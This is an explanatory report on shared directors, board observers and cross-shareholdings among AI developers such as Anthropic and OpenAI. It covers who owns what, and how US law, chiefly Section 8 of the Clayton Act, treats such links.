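# Board interlocks and cross-investment among AI developers

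## What are board interlocks and cross-investments?

A board interlock is one person serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. A cross-investment is one company owning part of a competitor without controlling it. Rivals may also share an investor. American competition law has addressed such links for more than a century, because someone with an interest in two rivals has a reason to weaken competition between them and often a chance to pass secrets from one to the other. Such links now exist among AI developers, the companies that train their own large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A shared director or investor might also carry safety practices from one developer to another.

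### What a board does

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors in charge of a company's business. Directors must be individual people, and they normally decide by majority vote. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the top executives. Managers do the daily work. A single director therefore cannot order a company to do anything, but has a vote, a voice in the discussion and a great deal of access to the company.

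Law lecturer Florence Thépot writes in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Interlocking* (2023) that board members see strategic, accounting and commercial information, as well as details of executives' hiring and pay. *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (Reynolds, 2023) reports that a Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, has called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". This right extends to the company's confidential legal advice. At an AI developer, it would also cover plans for the next model and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, if management puts them in writing.

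Directors owe the company two duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and bars them from profiting from its confidential information. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, though Delaware courts usually step in only for gross negligence. According to the law firm Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company*, a director appointed by a single investor still owes these duties to the company and all its shareholders. So a person on two rival boards owes full loyalty to each. When both companies want the same customer or engineer, it is hard to see how that person could advise either one honestly without failing the other.

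### The kinds of link

Take two invented AI developers, Alder and Birch, which sell competing coding assistants, and an invented venture capital firm called Heron.

If Ms Ortiz is a director of two rival companies, Alder and Birch, that is a board interlock. It is also an interlock if she is Alder's finance chief and a director only of Birch. In an investor-level interlock, two people from the same investment firm sit on the two boards. For example, if one Heron partner is a director of Alder and another is a director of Birch, Heron has a representative on each board even though neither partner sits on both.

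A board observer may attend board meetings and read board papers but has no vote. If Heron sends Mr Lund to Birch's meetings as an observer, his seat connects Heron to Birch. It links two rivals, Alder and Birch, only if Heron also has a tie to Alder, or if Alder is the investor that sends him.

Ownership can link companies even if they share no directors. If Alder buys 10% of Birch, that is a cross-investment. If a pension fund owns 5% of each company, that is common ownership, which means the same outside investor owns parts of several competitors. Either kind of stake may consist of non-voting stock, which carries a claim on profits and value but ordinarily no vote. An investor may also negotiate information rights, which are contractual rights to receive the company's accounts, plans or other internal information.

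Investors often combine several of these, which is one reason the terms get confused. Observers cause the most confusion because they look like directors to outsiders, but their legal position is quite different. According to *The Board Observer*, by Gasaway and Winter (2025), two partners at the law firm Skadden, observers owe the company no fiduciary duties and their access depends entirely on a contract. The contract usually lets them attend every meeting and receive every board paper, except confidential legal advice. It often excludes trade secrets too if the observer's employer might compete with the company. Observers' duty of confidentiality also comes from the contract. Until 2020, the model clause of the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's US trade body, required observers to treat information in a "fiduciary manner"; the association then removed those words.

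Some investors want an observer seat because the ban on interlocks mentions directors and officers but not observers. The best-known case in AI is Microsoft, which became a non-voting observer at OpenAI in November 2023 and gave up the role in July 2024 under regulatory scrutiny (Packin and Alon-Beck, *Board Observers*).

### Why venture capital produces these links

A venture capital firm raises money from large investors, buys minority stakes in young private companies, and makes most of its profit on the few that succeed. Its partners tend to specialise because judging a company takes knowledge of its field, so the firm's investments cluster in those fields. Backing several companies in one field also spreads the risk when nobody can tell which will succeed.

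Investment funds routinely reserve a board seat in the investment contract, according to Miles, Lemley and Van Loo in *Anticompetitive Directors*. The Delaware Code lets a company give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors. The lead investor in a funding round may get a director, while smaller investors generally get only a board observer or quarterly updates from management. In a January 2024 survey that Gasaway and Winter cite, 82% of venture funds said they used observers.

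Board seats that were harmless when they were filled can later link competitors, without any new appointment, as companies expand. Two startups that sold different products when a fund invested in them may both start selling a third. This also happens at large companies. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, sat on Apple's board while Google was moving into phone software. He resigned from the board in 2009 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, took up the matter.

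Miles and colleagues tried to count such links among 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America, using lists of directors and competitors from PitchBook, a data provider for investors. Of these, 5.4% had a board interlock or an investor-level interlock with a competitor. But PitchBook listed only one or two directors for many of the companies. Among the 21,294 companies with at least five listed directors, the share was 13.4% overall and 16.9% in information technology. Investor-level interlocks were more common than board interlocks across these 21,294 companies, at 9.9% against 8.1%.

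In the same data, about two-thirds of the board interlocks involved a director who worked for an investment firm, and in 36% of them that firm had invested in both competitors. In 65.7% of the cases where PitchBook had complete dates, the firm had invested on or before the day its employee joined the board.

The totals miss some interlocks because the data omits some directors. They may also be inflated, because PitchBook's board lists include observers and advisory members, and the study treats two companies as competitors if either is listed as a competitor of the other. A startup can therefore count as Google's competitor even if Google's list doesn't include it. The 13.4% figure better indicates how common these links are than how often companies break the law.

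Companies also have good reasons to want such directors, since someone who has watched several firms in a field grow knows which mistakes are common and whom to hire. Miles and colleagues, who want stricter enforcement, concede that in emerging industries with very few experts, the benefit of that experience to young companies may outweigh the risk to competition.

### What can travel along a link

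In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department identify three dangers of owning a partial stake in another company. The investor may influence how that company competes, may see its confidential information, and may itself have less reason to compete. The Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights* reports that both agencies decided to keep using the guidelines under the second Trump administration. The list covers only harms, but influence can also do good. For example, a director might bring a better way of testing products from one company to another. For AI developers, it is therefore more useful to consider practices, incentives and information separately, because each passes between companies under different conditions.

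A practice spreads when someone has seen it work at one company and has a voice in another. Suppose Alder's board delays a release until outside testers have finished, and Ms Ortiz sees that the delay did little harm. She can propose the same at Birch. Her vote helps only slightly, because a majority must agree and an observer could make the same case with a question. A shareholder without a seat knows much less, but can still press Birch to copy what Alder has made public, such as a safety framework (a developer's published policy tying dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards). Bad practices can spread the same way. A director who saw one company skip a test without harm may tell another that the test is a waste of money.

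Owning part of a competitor can reduce a company's incentive to compete with it. If Alder owns 10% of Birch, then for every dollar of profit that Birch wins at Alder's expense, Alder's stake gains about ten cents in value. The effect does not require a seat on Birch's board, knowledge of its plans or voting shares. Birch owns no part of Alder, so it has as much reason to compete as before. Common ownership works less directly. The pension fund would like both companies to prosper, but it does not set Alder's prices, so its interests matter only if they influence the people who do. Miles and colleagues note that scholars have not established how large passive shareholders would exert that influence. A venture partner who sits on a board can influence the company much more directly, and also has a personal share in the fund's profits. Thépot suggests that even without a financial stake, people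 who meet regularly in boardrooms may become less willing to compete aggressively with each other.

For information to pass between two companies, someone must have access to it at one, and someone at the other must be able to use it. Neither a vote nor a stake is necessary. The most important kind is competitively sensitive information, meaning facts such as future prices, product plans or technical methods that would change how a rival competes. In a board interlock, the transfer has in a sense already happened, because Ms Ortiz cannot forget Alder's plans when she attends Birch's meeting. In an investor-level interlock, the two Heron partners must first talk to each other, or a colleague must read both sets of papers. An information barrier is a set of rules meant to prevent this by stopping people inside one firm from sharing what they learn from different companies.

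Delaware courts have differed on how freely directors may share company information with the investors they represent. In March 2023 Laster ruled on a dispute between FairXchange and two venture funds that had invested in it. FairXchange had sold itself to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Ira Weiss, who managed the funds, had been one of its three directors. Laster held that the company could not withhold its legal advice from the funds, because a director who represents an investor is implicitly expected to be able to share information with it. Reynolds reports that a company can prevent this sharing by contract or by forming a committee without the director, and that the expectation also ends once the director knows that the interests of the company and the investor openly conflict.

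Ten months later, another judge of the same court ruled more strictly. The investor Carl Icahn's firm had used confidential material from a director it had nominated at the life sciences company Illumina, and the judge struck that material from the firm's lawsuit. A nominee may share such material only in limited circumstances, according to Mondaq's *If You Have Someone Else's Stuff, You've Gotta Give It Back* (2024). Weiss both managed the funds and sat on the board, as venture partners usually do, so the FairXchange ruling is probably the better guide to venture capital.

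However, The D&O Diary's *Calumet and VC Board Designee Risk* (2026) argues that a January 2026 ruling by Laster, in a case about a litigation finance venture, exposes venture firms to more lawsuits. If a firm's partner sits on a board and is involved in a breach of duty there, a court may more readily infer that the firm knowingly took part.

| Link | Practices | Incentives | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
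| Board interlock | Yes | Weakly, unless the person or employer has a stake | Yes, directly |
| Investor-level interlock | Yes, if the colleagues compare notes | Yes, if the firm has a stake in both | Yes, if the colleagues talk |
| Board observer with a tie to a rival | Yes, by persuasion | Only through a financial stake | Yes, within the contract |
| Cross-investment alone | Hardly | Yes, for the company that owns the stake | Only with information rights |
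| Common ownership alone | Weakly, through pressure on managers | Yes for the owner, uncertain for managers | Only with information rights |

Safety practices cannot always be separated from confidential information. A developer's method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon is a safety practice, but it may also be a trade secret and may reveal what the model can do. A director who shares it with a rival could therefore spread a safety practice while breaching confidentiality.

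### Brandeis and the ban of 1914

The classic attack on interlocks is *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It* (Brandeis, 1914), a collection of magazine articles by Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. Brandeis argued that a small group of bankers, the "money trust", controlled much of American industry through seats on its boards. He called interlocks "the root of many evils" and wrote that they suppress competition between rivals and breed disloyalty when the companies trade with each other, since "no man can serve two masters".

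Brandeis's main illustration was a chain of deals. A railroad sells bonds to the bank J. P. Morgan & Co., which borrows the money from a trust company and resells the bonds to an insurer. The railroad spends the proceeds on rails from United States Steel, which buys from General Electric. Morgan or one of his partners is a director of every company in the chain, and the bank profits along the way. Brandeis admitted that the example was partly made up, but thought it true to how the system worked.

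Courts of the time accepted deals between companies with a common director so long as that director's vote was not needed. Brandeis thought this naive, because "the most effective work is done before any vote is taken". His remark applies equally well to board observers, who have no vote. He also held that interlocks would be unjustified even if they were proven to benefit every stockholder, because they threatened industrial and political liberty. This part of his case is political, so studies of prices could not settle it.

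Brandeis wanted a simple rule, "Serve one Master only", and complained that a congressional committee would ban shared directors only at national banks. Congress went beyond banking that same year with Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which bans board interlocks between competing corporations above certain sizes. The Supreme Court held in a 1983 case that Miles and colleagues cite that the ban does not apply to banks. The ban also does not cover interlocks between a company and its suppliers or customers, which Brandeis had condemned too.

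### Why the links matter for AI

The harm from railroad interlocks was mostly high rates, poor service and concentrated power. With advanced AI, the product itself may also be dangerous. Suppose tests at Alder show that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, and Ms Ortiz hears this at a board meeting. She might ask Birch whether it has run the same tests, and Birch might become more careful. She might instead persuade Birch to delay a competing product, leaving customers without a cheaper or better option. Or she might accidentally reveal how Alder's engineers produced the ability, and Birch, which has weaker security, would then have it too.

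The second outcome is harder to judge in AI than in most industries. Antitrust law treats weaker competition as a harm because customers pay more and get less. But an AI developer under less pressure from a rival may test longer before a release, or it may keep the extra profit and test no more than before.

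## Which AI developers share directors or investors?

Most of the documented links among AI developers in December 2026 involve Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia each own part of both companies, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, so their stakes are cross-investments. Shared directors are harder to trace than shared owners, partly because private American companies do not have to publish who attends their board meetings.

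### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two largest outside holdings from the company's final prospectus. Amazon has 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and Google has 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. By then Amazon had paid in about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. Amazon and Google also sell their own models, Nova and Gemini, which compete with Anthropic's Claude.

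Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N shares, which carry no votes and are held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Shareholders elect the rest, but a single share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes, so Amazon and Google could not elect a director against the founders' wishes even if their shares had votes. A Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

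The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The employees vote through a special class of stock. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor.

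Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic understates its claim on the company, because Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the notes have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. A cap stops Amazon from converting notes when its stake would exceed 12%. Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing, so Anthropic issued only about 293 million of the shares in November. The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic will repay any that are left in cash when they fall due. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%. Its 14.6% stake is already above 12%, so the cap is presumably calculated differently from the published percentage.

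Fortune (2026) reported in June that a contract also limited Google's stake in Anthropic to 15%. In April Google had committed up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. At the offering price, $30 billion would buy about 2.7% of the company, which would take Google past 15%. If the limit still applies, the two companies would have to raise it, or Google would have to invest some of the money in another form.

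Alongside the public offering, seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought $26 billion of stock at $83 a share in a private placement (a sale to chosen buyers). Google and Nvidia spent $10 billion each, the chip designer AMD spent $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft spent $1 billion each. The investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC spent the remaining $500 million. Google's 13.4% stake includes the shares it bought in this placement. Nvidia's $10 billion bought 0.91% of the company, and Microsoft's $1 billion bought about 0.09%.

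Microsoft's total stake must be larger than that. It had committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to Fortune. In the quarter ending in June 2026, months before the placement, Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Nvidia had committed up to $10 billion at the same time as Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors think the November purchase fulfilled Nvidia's commitment, but say this is their own inference.

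These percentages depend on which shares are counted. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, which at $83 a share makes it worth about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion in the headlines comes from a count of 18.1 billion, which adds employees' options, Amazon's remaining notes and other shares the company may have to issue. On the wider count, Amazon's shares and notes together come to about 19%, and Google's shares to just under 10%.

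Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It adds that cloud providers, which rent it computing power, may favour other customers, including competitors they have invested in, and may gain insight into Anthropic's operations.

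Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that a partner has abused its position. But Anthropic does depend on its cloud partners, and an investor that also supplies a company's computing capacity and sells its products can apply pressure without a vote. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces.

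### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI is still a private company, so the figures are rougher. Microsoft is its largest shareholder, but only the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appoints the board. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and the foundation's at 26%. The foundation also holds rights to more shares, which *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) values at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

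Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion by 31 March 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town, which also gives the 27% figure. The post also reports that Microsoft uses the equity method of accounting, in which an investor adds its share of another company's profit or loss to its own results. Microsoft gave up its board observer role in 2024, but to use this method it must still receive at least OpenAI's regular results.

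Microsoft's share may have fallen since the spring, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the round reached $122 billion in March and that Microsoft joined it. If all $122 billion bought new shares at the February price, an investor that started with 27% and bought none would end up with about 23%. Microsoft bought some, so its share is probably between 23% and 27%, unless the 27% already accounts for the round.

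SoftBank paid its $30 billion to OpenAI in three equal parts, in April, July and October. That brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news item on SoftBank's results. Amazon finished paying its $50 billion by the end of July and owns roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a Financial Times report. Nvidia promised $30 billion in the same round. If it has paid in full at the same price as Amazon, it owns about 3%.

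In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it may raise up to $9 billion more. Deutscher cites Bloomberg, whose sources did not name the investors. The full $20 billion would buy only 1.6% of the company, so the other stakes would hardly change. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and its prospectus should then give exact figures for many of the stakes estimated here.

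### Companies that own part of both

The table below covers the main corporate holders. A dash means that the filings and reports above leave the point open.

| Holder | Company | Size of stake | Votes | Board or observer seat | Information rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all notes convert | None | — | — |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | None | No board seat | — |
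| Nvidia | Anthropic | 0.9% from the placement | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | 0.09% from the placement, plus an earlier investment | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in spring 2026 | Does not appoint the board | Observer until July 2024 | At least financial results |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% | — | — | — |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | — | — | — |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 3% (estimate) | — | — | — |

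Information rights are the least visible part of these deals. Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing. Such agreements usually let large investors see a company's accounts and budgets. This right usually ends when the company lists, because it must then publish its accounts. Separate commercial contracts can still give a partner access to other information. Anthropic blacked out parts of its contracts with Amazon and Google, including the revenue targets on which some of Google's money depends.

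Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but each has a much larger stake in one of them. Amazon's shares in Anthropic are worth about $161 billion, and its remaining notes add roughly $128 billion. Its 5% of OpenAI is worth about $62 billion at the November valuation. Microsoft has much more in OpenAI than in Anthropic. Siegler (2026) argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that large technology companies use such stakes to hedge their own AI work and to counter similar deals by their competitors. The order of events fits this argument. Microsoft backed OpenAI first and then invested in Anthropic, Amazon's partner, and Amazon invested in OpenAI a few months later.

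Nvidia's stakes are closer to common ownership than to cross-investment because it mainly sells chips. It gains if either company buys more of them, and if either takes customers from a rival's model, Nvidia has less to lose than Amazon or Google.

### xAI, Mistral and the investment funds

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and xAI's investors became SpaceX shareholders. SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The merger may have created a cross-investment by accident. Google and the fund manager Fidelity together bought just under 10% of SpaceX in 2015, when it had little or no AI business. If Google has kept its shares, it now owns part of the company that develops Grok, a direct competitor of Gemini.

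ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in September 2025 and received about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. ASML does not train large general-purpose models, so its stake does not link two AI developers. Nvidia has also invested in Mistral, as well as in xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, so these four developers share an investor.

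Several investment funds have bought into more than one developer:

- **Venture capital:** Lightspeed invested in Mistral in 2023, xAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz has backed OpenAI, xAI and Mistral.
- **Sovereign funds:** Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in xAI in 2024 and in Anthropic in 2025.
- **Mutual funds:** Fidelity invested in xAI in 2024 and helped lead Anthropic's round of September 2025.

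These are purchases, and a fund may since have sold some or all of its shares. They also bring very different amounts of influence. An early venture investor often gets a board seat, but investors in the recent giant rounds buy very small stakes. Anthropic's May 2026 round raised about $41 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the entire round bought only about 4% of the company. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, the source for these figures, names Altimeter, Amazon, Baillie Gifford and Brookfield among the main investors. Altimeter, whose founder Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic's progress in the announcement, Anthropic (2026), had also invested in OpenAI in 2024. A small shareholder in both companies has little power over either unless it also has a board seat or close ties to management.

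### Shared directors and near cases

The best-known shared director in AI is Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in 2023. Three other appointments nearly qualify as board interlocks between AI developers.

Marc Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008. His venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, later invested in three of Meta's competitors in AI. This is an investor-level interlock only if a colleague of his sits on a competitor's board. The conflict of interest exists either way, because a director in Andreessen's position can hear Meta's plans for its models while his firm stands to profit from rival models' success.

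Bret Taylor became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023, the same year he co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. Sierra is not an AI developer as this report uses the term, because it builds its products largely on other companies' models. But OpenAI also sells businesses tools for building agents, so whether the two compete depends on how broadly one defines the market. OpenAI's expansion into business software has made a broad definition more plausible.

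Mike Krieger joined the board of Figma, a design software company that also does not develop large general-purpose models, in 2025, while he was Anthropic's chief product officer. He resigned from the board in April 2026, when Anthropic was about to release its own design tool. As with Eric Schmidt's seat at Apple, one company had expanded into the other's market. General-purpose models make this more likely, since the same model can write software, answer customers' complaints and design a web page. Many of the outside board seats held by an AI developer's executives may therefore be at future competitors.

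### How common are shared directors elsewhere?

There are too few AI developers for statistics on them alone to mean much, but the count by Miles and colleagues across the wider economy offers a comparison. Any such count depends heavily on which companies are treated as competitors, and each of the main studies defined competitors differently.

Yaron Nili studied large public companies in the S&P 1500 index and found 2,180 overlapping directorships among rivals in 2016, counting companies as rivals if they shared a standard industry code. These codes are a crude measure of competition. Miles and colleagues point out that a company that makes only sinks shares a code with one that makes only toilets, though nobody chooses between the two products.

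Manjunath and colleagues looked at all 2,241 public biotechnology companies and found that more than 20% had shared a director with another company in the industry at some point. Among those with high revenue, the number rose from 107 in 2011 to 256 in 2020. They found fewer cases, though still dozens, using narrower tests, such as whether two companies had applied to sell drugs for the same disease or whether one named the other as a core competitor in its filings.

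Miles and colleagues relied on PitchBook's lists of competitors. PitchBook compiles them from research its staff do by hand, lists from another company, search data such as the names people most often type after "Uber vs.", and software that finds similar companies. These lists probably come closer than industry codes to how investors see a market, and they cover private companies, which the earlier studies left out. But PitchBook keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot check how many of the supposed rivals compete.

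The rates vary a great deal by industry, and software is above average:

| Companies with at least five known directors | Board interlock | Investor-level interlock | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 8.1% | 9.9% | 13.4% |
| Information technology | 9.5% | 13.7% | 16.9% |
| Software only | 10.5% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Pharmaceuticals and biotechnology | 18.2% | 24.6% | 30.1% |

Companies without revenue were also more likely to have a link (23.2%) than those with revenue (12.8%). We would expect this if venture investors are the main source of links, because young companies depend on them most. The dates partly support this explanation, since investment firms had usually invested before their employee joined the board. In 25.3% of cases, however, the employee joined first and the firm invested later, typically after about six months. Startups may sometimes offer a board seat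 to attract an investment.

The results table in Miles and colleagues' paper gives 1,777 instances of individuals on the boards of two direct competitors, involving 2,309 different companies. The introduction mistakenly gives 2,309 as the number of instances.

Some of the study's errors inflate the rates and others reduce them. A few interlocks connect a parent company with its own subsidiary, which the law allows, but removing every majority-owned subsidiary lowered the overall rate only slightly, from 13.4% to 12.9%. Missing directors are a bigger problem. The data lists an average of 3.5 directors per company, while the average American public company has 10.8, so the study must miss many interlocks. Restricting the sample to companies with five known directors reduces this problem but may over-represent companies with many investors, which are the most likely to share directors. PitchBook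 serves investors and probably has the fullest records for those companies.

The study counts people on boards, not shares, so it also omits the type of link between AI developers that involves the most money. For example, it would not include Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic.

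## What does the law forbid?

American law is much stricter about shared directors than about owning shares in a rival, although the largest links among AI developers are shareholdings. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans most board interlocks between sizeable competitors outright. Section 7 bans a purchase of shares only if it is likely to lessen competition substantially, and whoever brings the case has to prove that.

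### The elements of Section 8

The ban in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* applies only while one person holds both posts, so a director may leave one company and join its rival the next day. It has covered directors since 1914 and officers since 1990, but only those officers whom the board elects or chooses. On its plain wording, a head of research whom Alder's chief executive appointed could sit on Birch's board, despite knowing more about Alder's unreleased models than any outside director.

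Each corporation must have more than $54,402,000 in "capital, surplus, and undivided profits", which is roughly its net worth. The FTC adjusts this figure every year in line with the size of the economy, and the 2026 figure took effect on 16 January (Cadwalader, *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act*, 2026). Most companies that can afford to train a large general-purpose model will easily exceed it.

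Since 1990 the law has also excused companies that compete only a little. A company's "competitive sales" are its revenue, in its last completed fiscal year, from products that compete with the other company's. An interlock is lawful if any one of these is true:

- either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200;
- either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its own total sales;
- each company's competitive sales are below 4% of its own total sales.

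The 2% exception could matter a great deal in AI because some developers are part of very large companies. A company with $400 billion in sales could earn almost $8 billion from AI models and still lawfully share a director with a developer that sells only AI models. Competing revenue may also be hard to measure when a company gives its model away inside a search engine or an office suite.

The first exception exempts any laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, even if it has raised billions. Miles and colleagues treat the present ban as covering only companies that already earn revenue in the same market, and they suggest extending it to potential competitors, though they think there is a plausible argument that Congress meant to include them.

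The law allows a grace period when companies become competitors later. A director who was eligible when elected may stay for one year after the event that made the two posts incompatible. Because the sales exceptions depend on the last completed fiscal year, the grace period may start only once a full year's accounts show enough competing revenue, rather than when a rival product goes on sale.

### Why nobody has to prove harm

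The government does not have to show that an interlock led to higher prices or leaked secrets. This rule comes from *United States v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (Weinfeld, 1953), the first court decision on what Section 8 means by competitors. Sidney Weinberg was a director of both the department store chain Sears and the tyre maker B. F. Goodrich. The companies admitted that their shops sold the same seven kinds of goods, including tyres and toys, in 97 communities, where together they sold about $80 million of these goods in 1951. But they argued that Section 8 applied only if a merger between them would be illegal, and that the government had not shown this.

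The judge, Edward Weinfeld, disagreed because Section 8 defines competitors as companies for which an agreement to eliminate competition between them would violate "any of the antitrust laws". Competitors that agree to fix prices or divide up territory break those laws whatever their market share, so almost any two companies that compete meet the definition. Weinfeld also thought a merger test unworkable because a court would have to judge the purpose of a merger that nobody had planned. The government did not accuse Weinberg of any actual scheme, but that made no difference because Congress had wanted to remove the opportunity for one.

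Two appeals courts have since favoured a narrower rule in passing remarks. In 2012 one suggested that Section 8 bars an interlock only where the law would also bar a merger. Miles and colleagues reply that this reading contradicts the statute's text, and that Congress considered and rejected the same test in 1990.

The penalty for an illegal interlock is mild. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Judgment* (1953) gave Weinberg until 30 September to leave one board and barred him from serving on both again. Judge Weinfeld refused to issue a broader order against future interlocks because he had no evidence that anyone intended to keep breaking the law. The agencies have traditionally settled for a resignation or a withdrawn nomination, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Disconnecting Companies* (2025).

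The company that chose the director also breaks the law, and the FTC can order it to remove the director. But Miles and colleagues found no private case over an interlock that ended in damages, so companies usually keep whatever they gained. The larger legal risk is indirect. The lawyer Sayyed (2025) explains in *Board Observers Are Subject To The Antitrust Laws' Prohibition On Interlocking Directorates* that an interlock can help prove an illegal agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which can bring criminal fines and substantial damages.

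### Can an investment firm be a director?

The agencies now apply Section 8 to investment firms, board observers and companies that are not corporations, as Nelson, Schwartz and colleagues describe in *All A-Board* (2026). Courts have endorsed little of this. The theory with the most support is deputization, which treats a firm as serving on a board when its representative sits there. If that theory is right, Section 8 can also reach an investor whose representatives sit on the boards of competing companies.

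The main decision is *Reading Intern., Inc. v. Oaktree Capital Management LLC* (2003). The investment firm Oaktree owned 40% of one cinema chain and 17% of another, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Oaktree's president sat on one chain's board, and another of its senior executives sat on the other's. An independent cinema owner sued. Oaktree argued that only a human being can be a director, that members of Congress in 1914 had spoken of "individuals", and that Congress was worried about one person knowing two companies' secrets.

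The court rejected all three arguments. The Clayton Act defines a "person" to include corporations, and a corporation can act only through people. The court reasoned that if a firm controls how its representative votes, the firm is in effect serving on the board. The court also saw little difference between one person sitting on both boards and two colleagues sitting on one each, since colleagues can tell each other what they heard.

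The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not find that Oaktree had broken the law. The cinema owner would still have had to show that the two men sat on the boards as Oaktree's "puppets or instrumentalities". Sharing an employer would not have been enough. In 1974, a court had called the theory novel but did not decide whether it was valid, and in 1987 an appeals court dismissed a similar claim for lack of supporting facts.

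Miles and colleagues think many venture firms would meet the test. A firm can instruct its partners, judge their results and dismiss them, and board service is often part of their job. In the study's data, the firm had invested in one or both companies in 77.7% of cases. The best defence is probably that each partner owes a duty of loyalty to the company, so a partner who followed the firm's orders would breach that duty. A court would then have to use emails, notes of the firm's meetings and the contract that created the board seat to decide how the partners behaved. Challenging an investor-level interlock is therefore much slower and more expensive than challenging an ordinary shared director.

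### Observers and companies that are not corporations

The argument for including observers is weaker. The Department of Justice and FTC's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, warns that if Section 8 did not cover observers, companies could avoid it by changing a job title. The agencies first write that nobody can escape liability by serving as an observer, but then claim only that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances". The court dismissed Musk's Section 8 claim on other grounds.

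The statute's text favours the view that the ban on interlocks does not cover board observers. Congress defined officers in 1990 but did not mention observers, who lack a director's vote and duties. It would be much easier to apply the ban to an observer who secretly acts for a director of a rival than to one who openly represents an investor.

Section 8 also refers to two "corporations". Many businesses are instead limited liability companies or limited partnerships, which similarly protect their owners from the business's debts. The FTC treated a partnership as covered in a 2023 settlement, reasoning that the law predates the present use of these forms, as the law firm Bracewell (2023) explains. The law does predate the limited liability company, which dates from the 1970s, but American states had limited partnerships long before the law passed in 1914.

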